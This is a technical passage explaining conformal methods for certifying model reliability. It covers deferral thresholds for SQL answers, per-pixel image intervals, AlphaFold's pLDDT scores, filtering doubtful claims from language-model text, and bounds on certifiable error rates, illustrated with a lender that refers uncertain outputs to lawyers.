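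However, the stricter labels were not always right. Two SQL experts judged the answers from two of the models without seeing either method's labels. On questions calibrated with the single database, the risk was 20.0% for one model and 17.2% for the other, about twice the limit. This risk counts deferred questions as harmless, so the error rate among the answers users would see is higher.

The experts marked as wrong 15% to 18% of the answers that the test suite accepted, and only about 37% of those it rejected. Some questions were ambiguous, and Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of the benchmark's reference queries were defective. When the two experts agreed, each automatic method agreed with them on only 74% to 80% of answers.

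The labels can also distort comparisons between scores. If a developer uses the same databases to group the queries and to judge the answers, the same errors can affect both the score and the labels. In all 16 comparisons, a score looked better when the databases used to build it also supplied the labels. With labels from the test suite, grouping queries by the suite's databases raised the AUROC by about nine points for both models. With labels from experts, the same grouping raised it by 7.0 points for one model and only 1.5 for the other.

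A lender can reduce these problems by training the score on automatic labels and setting the threshold with expert labels, because calibration needs far fewer examples than training. If lawyers check the answers to 199 representative questions, the lender can apply the conformal abstention formula to their judgements, and the 10% limit will then apply to answers that a lawyer would reject.

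## Marking the unreliable parts of a generated output

Suppose a language model summarises a lease in 20 statements, one of which gives the wrong end date. If the lender has only one score for the whole summary, it must either accept the wrong date or send all 20 statements to a lawyer. Scoring each statement separately could let it send the lawyer only the end date and use the other 19 statements.

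### Reliable parts and a reliable whole

Even when each part of an output is scored as reliable, the whole output may be likely to contain an error. If an output has 100 parts, each right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, the probability that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. To raise this to 90%, each part would have to be right about 99.9% of the time.

Real errors are correlated. A model that misreads one clause may get five statements wrong, and a blurred patch in a scan affects many neighbouring pixels. If each output has 100 parts and each part is right 99% of the time, 99% of outputs are entirely right when the errors always occur together, but none are when every error falls in a different output. The developer therefore has to measure the reliability of whole outputs directly.

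### An interval for each pixel

An image model predicts a number for every pixel, so the lender's method for prices also works here. *Image-to-Image Regression with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification and Applications in Imaging* (Angelopoulos, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) studies networks that reconstruct a sharp image from incomplete data, such as a knee scan taken four times faster than usual. For each pixel, the network predicts a value f, a distance l below it and a distance u above it. The best version learns the two ends of the interval with the pinball loss at the 5% and 95% levels.

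Calibration then stretches or shrinks all the intervals by one factor, λ:

[f − λl, f + λu].

The developer starts with a large λ and reduces it for as long as

(average share of pixels outside their intervals) + √(log(1/δ) / (2n)) ≤ α,

where n is the number of calibration images. With α = δ = 10%, the developer can be 90% confident that the expected share of pixels outside their intervals in a new image is at most 10%.

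The formula counts images because pixels in the same image are not independent. With the 3,474 knee images used for calibration, the margin is 1.8 percentage points. An experiment on white blood cells had only 100 calibration images, so the margin would be 10.7 points and no λ could pass. Angelopoulos and colleagues used a tighter bound in their experiments.

They compared quantile regression with three alternatives, including a predicted error size and a normal distribution for each pixel. All four met the limit on both the cells and the knees, and quantile regression gave the narrowest intervals. In a third experiment, on microscope images of a fly's brain, the input already contained every fourth pixel of the target, and the intervals at those pixels correctly had zero width.

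A radiologist would receive the reconstruction with a map of interval widths, and could order a slower scan if the intervals were wide over something important. In one knee image, the network invented a detail and the intervals there were wide, but the guarantee does not ensure that this will happen in other images. It allows the intervals to miss up to 10% of pixels, which in a 320 by 320 image is 10,240 pixels, or a square about 100 pixels wide. An injury could fit inside that square, so the intervals could miss every pixel of the injury and still be within the limit.

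Angelopoulos and colleagues check for this problem by grouping pixels by interval width and comparing the share of misses in each group. This check can mislead. One alternative method gave nearly every pixel the same width, so pixels were grouped almost at random and the share of misses looked similar across groups.

Pixel intervals also don't show how pixels vary together. An uncertain patch might be entirely bright or entirely dark, depending on whether there is an injury, but the intervals would be the same if each pixel varied independently.

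### Confidence in residues and pairs of residues

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure, produces a learned error estimate for each residue (amino-acid unit) in the protein chain and another for each pair of residues.

The residue score, called pLDDT, predicts how well the distances from a residue to its neighbours match the true structure. In training, the developers calculate the actual match from a known structure by finding the share of distances that are right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and averaging the four shares. If these are 50%, 70%, 90% and 100%, the residue scores 77.5 out of 100. The network learns to predict this score while it learns to predict the structure, so pLDDT is a learned error estimate. Biologists usually treat a score above 90 as very reliable and one below 50 as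 a sign that the region may have no fixed shape.

A protein can consist of two rigid sections whose relative position is unknown. Every residue may still have a high score, because its distances to nearby residues are right. The pair score, called predicted aligned error, is designed for this case. It estimates how far residue j would be from its true position if the predicted and true structures were lined up at residue i. For two sections of 100 residues each, the predicted error might be 2 ångströms within each section and 25 between them. A biologist could then use the predicted shape of either section and determine their arrangement by experiment.

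Neither score comes with a conformal guarantee, and both can indicate high confidence in a wrong prediction. Crystallographers have found very confident predictions that disagree with experimental data, in local details and in the orientation of whole sections. AlphaFold 2 does not account for other molecules bound to the protein, which can change its shape. Some proteins also switch between two shapes, and a single confident prediction can describe at most one of them. A laboratory could calibrate the scores on recently solved structures, but the calibration would apply only to similar proteins under similar conditions.

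### Removing doubtful claims from a text

For text, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove the claims that are least likely to be true:

1. A language model splits each answer into separate claims.
2. Each claim gets a score. One method generates five more answers to the same question and counts how many support the claim.
3. For each of n past answers, the developer finds the lowest threshold at and above which every remaining claim is true.
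4. The developer picks one of these thresholds by the rule of split conformal calibration, for a permitted error rate α.
5. For a new answer, the system drops the claims below this threshold, and a language model joins the rest into a text.

Suppose an answer about a lease has true claims with scores of 5, 4 and 1 and a false claim with a score of 3. To remove the false claim, the threshold for this answer must be just above 3, which also removes the true claim with a score of 1. If new questions are exchangeable with the old ones and the final rewriting adds no claims, the probability that a filtered answer contains a false claim is at most α.

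Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method with GPT-4 on 50 biographies, 50 search queries and 50 mathematics problems, and labelled the claims by hand. The method removed about half the claims in the biographies, which raised the share without a false claim from about 25% to 80%. For search queries and mathematics, the share rose by about 15 percentage points from roughly 75%, and the method removed about a quarter of the claims for search queries and a tenth for mathematics. Each calibration set had only 25 answers, and the share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points between sets.

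Removing claims can also change the meaning of those that remain. GPT-4's answer to a question about John Estes listed four people with that name and included a note that it was unclear which one was meant. After filtering, the answer described only the blues guitarist. Every remaining claim may be true, but the user no longer learns that the question was ambiguous.

Chains of reasoning have a similar problem, because a step can depend on one that the filter removed. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as true. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) avoids deletion by sampling answers that already have high claim scores. It reports that these answers are more useful than filtered ones, especially where claims depend on one another.

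### Guarantees that vary by topic

The basic guarantee holds on average across topics. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) found that filtered answers were less often correct when their subjects were probably rare in the model's training data. They make the threshold depend on features of the question by fitting a quantile regression to the thresholds that past answers needed. If the features are topic labels, the guarantee holds on average within each topic. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) also gives separate guarantees for groups, and *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) reports that a threshold that depends on features improves reliability within subgroups.

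Cherian and colleagues also let the promised probability vary so that the answer keeps most of its content. When they asked GPT-3.5 how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee removed nearly the whole answer. Lowering the guarantee to 63% preserved almost all of it. When they aimed to keep at least 70% of the claims across a set of medical questions, the promised probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85%. Calibration makes these probabilities accurate on average, so a lender could use them for deferral, for example by sending any answer below 80% to a lawyer.

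Better claim scores allow more claims to be kept under the same guarantee. When Cherian and colleagues learned a combination of four scores instead of counting supporting answers, the average share of claims kept at the 90% level rose from 24% to 39%.

Rehman and Yeh (2026) show in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that filtering to meet a strict target can remove most of the claims in a model's answers. Their system searches for documents up to three times, using what it has found to write the next query. They tested two language models on three sets of questions, aiming for 95% of filtered answers to have no unsupported claim. The filter raised the share of such answers from between 55.6% and 76.0% to between 95.8% and 97.2%. But it kept only 4% to 31% of the claims, and in one setting only 9.7% of answers had any content left.

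Rehman and Yeh count an empty answer as a success, much as conformal abstention counts a deferral as harmless. In the setting where 9.7% of answers were non-empty, between 2.8% and 4.2% of all answers failed. Only non-empty answers could fail, so 29% to 43% of the non-empty answers contained an unsupported claim.

Two features of the experiment help explain the lost content. First, each calibration set had only 30 answers, so the 95% threshold was the highest of their 30 scores, and a single bad answer could determine it. Second, the claim score measured how similar a claim was to the retrieved documents. If a document says a lease ends in 2085, a claim that it ends in 2095 is probably almost as similar to the document as the correct claim is.

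Language models also labelled the claims in both this study and *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), so the guarantees depend on those labels being correct.

### Sampling until the set contains an acceptable answer

A system can also return several candidates with a guarantee that at least one is acceptable. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) sample answers one at a time. They discard an answer if the model gave it a low probability or if it is too similar to one already in the set. They stop when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or after 20 samples.

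If each sample were acceptable with probability p, independently of the others, k samples would contain an acceptable one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 40%, five samples give 92%. With p = 10%, it takes 22 samples to reach 90%, which is more than the budget allows.

Real samples are not independent, so Quach and colleagues calibrate the three thresholds on past questions. For each setting of the thresholds, they count the questions for which the set contains no acceptable answer. A setting passes if so few failures would be unlikely if the true failure rate were above the limit ε. With 200 questions, ε = 10% and a 5% chance of a false pass, a setting can fail on at most 12 questions. They use some of the calibration data to rank promising settings and the rest to test them in that order, stopping at the first setting that does not pass. Among the settings that pass, they choose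 one that gives small sets with few unnecessary samples. If none passes, the system abstains from the task.

Set size takes the place of interval width. A lender could accept small sets and send larger ones to a lawyer, but a small set can be wrong, just as a narrow interval can. If the model gives one wrong answer a high probability, sampling may stop immediately. As with intervals, the lender should recalibrate on the cases it would accept.

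Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions. Average failure rates stayed below the limits. On trivia, the stopping rules based on the model's probabilities gave sets that were, on average, less than half as large as those from drawing a fixed number of samples. They judged acceptability automatically, so an expert might reject some of the outputs they counted as acceptable. An X-ray report passed if another model assigned it the same 14 labels as the radiologist's report, and a summary passed if its wording overlapped enough with a human-written one.

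A second threshold marks sentences as reliable. It ensures, with a stated confidence, that all marked sentences are correct in at least a fraction 1 − α of cases. A separate classifier worked better here than the language model's own probabilities, probably because the model can assign a low probability to a correct sentence that follows an incorrect one.

### What the reviewer receives

| Output | What the reviewer receives | Reason to defer | Error that can remain hidden |
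|---|---|---|---|
| Image | A region of wide pixel intervals | The region covers something important | A small area where the intervals are narrow and wrong |
| Protein structure | A doubtful residue or pair of residues | The intended use depends on that shape or distance | A different shape under other conditions |
| Text | An answer without its doubtful claims | Little remains, or the promised probability is low | A missing claim that changes the meaning |
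| Set of answers | A list of candidates | The list is long | A list with no acceptable answer |

A marked region or residue pair shows an expert where to look. A list of complete answers takes longer to review because the expert has to compare them and choose one. Claim filtering removes the claims that a reviewer should check. A lender with a lawyer available would do better to highlight those claims instead. The guarantee would then apply to the unhighlighted claims, and the lawyer could keep any highlighted ones that are true.

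### When a limit on errors cannot be certified

For some tasks, a guarantee is possible only if the system defers a large share of its outputs. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) studies this for structured outputs, such as a list of names extracted from a document, a form with fixed fields, a short answer or a category. The loss for a list or form depends on how many entries are wrong. But the system accepts or defers each output as a whole, so one wrong field can send a mostly correct form to a reviewer.

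Suppose the average loss before deferral is μ, the limit on accepted outputs is α, and no output has a loss above M. If the system accepts a share p of outputs, then

μ ≤ αp + M(1 − p),

and so it must defer at least (μ − α) / (M − α) of them. With M = 1, this is the minimum that Liu and colleagues cite. It is higher when M is smaller, because each deferral removes less error. With μ = 15% and α = 10%, the system must defer at least 5.6% of outputs if M is 1, but 21% if M is one third. This refinement made no difference in Kotte's own tests, where M was below 1 only for forms, whose average loss of 3.3% was already below the usual limits.

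To certify a threshold, Kotte compares three upper bounds on the loss among accepted outputs. The Hoeffding bound adds a margin that depends only on the sample size. The Bernstein bound adds a smaller margin when losses vary little. With 200 accepted outputs and 90% confidence, the Hoeffding margin is 8.7 percentage points. The Bernstein margin is 5.2 points if 1% of the outputs are wrong, but 10.4 points if 20% are wrong.

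The third bound uses betting. The developer starts with a balance of 1 and multiplies it by 1 + κ(α − r) after each accepted output with loss r, where κ is the size of the bet. With α = 10% and the largest permitted bet, 0.5, a correct output multiplies the balance by 1.05 and a completely wrong one by 0.55. The threshold passes if the balance reaches 10, which takes about 48 correct outputs in a row. One completely wrong output cancels the gains from about 12 correct ones.

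Kotte tested six open-weight language models on eight datasets, with up to six confidence scores for each. The table shows how many combinations of model, dataset, score and limit each bound certified.

| Bound | Limits up to 20% (716 combinations) | Limit of 30% (179) | Limit of 40% (179) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 51 | 42 | 57 |
| Bernstein | 72 | 35 | 48 |
| Betting | 80 | 41 | 55 |

None of the combinations certified at limits up to 20% exceeded its limit on the test data. But 72 of the 80 successes with betting came from the 88 combinations whose losses varied little. The minimum deferral rate only partly explains the failures among the other combinations. At a 10% limit, it averaged 40% for extracting names, so a system with a perfect score could still accept up to 60% of outputs. The actual scores were much worse at ranking errors. Agreement between repeated answers was the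 best score on seven of the eight datasets, with AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.82. The overall success rate of 11% includes results from many weak scores, so a developer who chooses a good one could do better.

Kotte also calibrated systems on one dataset and used them on another, where the average loss was between 40% and 84%. The loss on accepted outputs exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 tests. With an adaptive threshold, it exceeded the limit just as often at all seven step sizes. This is weak evidence against adaptive methods, because the published update appears to have the wrong sign. It lowers the confidence threshold after a large loss, which lets more outputs through.

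A monitor that learns the loss of every output, including the deferred ones, never exceeded the limit in these 16 tests. Deferring everything would also have passed, but the monitor accepted 65% to 97% of outputs on easier data, where the limit was achievable.

Kotte proves that if losses are measured only for accepted outputs, a system cannot guarantee this limit at every moment when the data can change arbitrarily, unless it accepts nothing. Lee and colleagues' method for learning from user ratings is consistent with this result because its guarantee covers the number of errors over a long run. A developer would need to check deferred outputs as well as accepted ones to get a guarantee at every moment.
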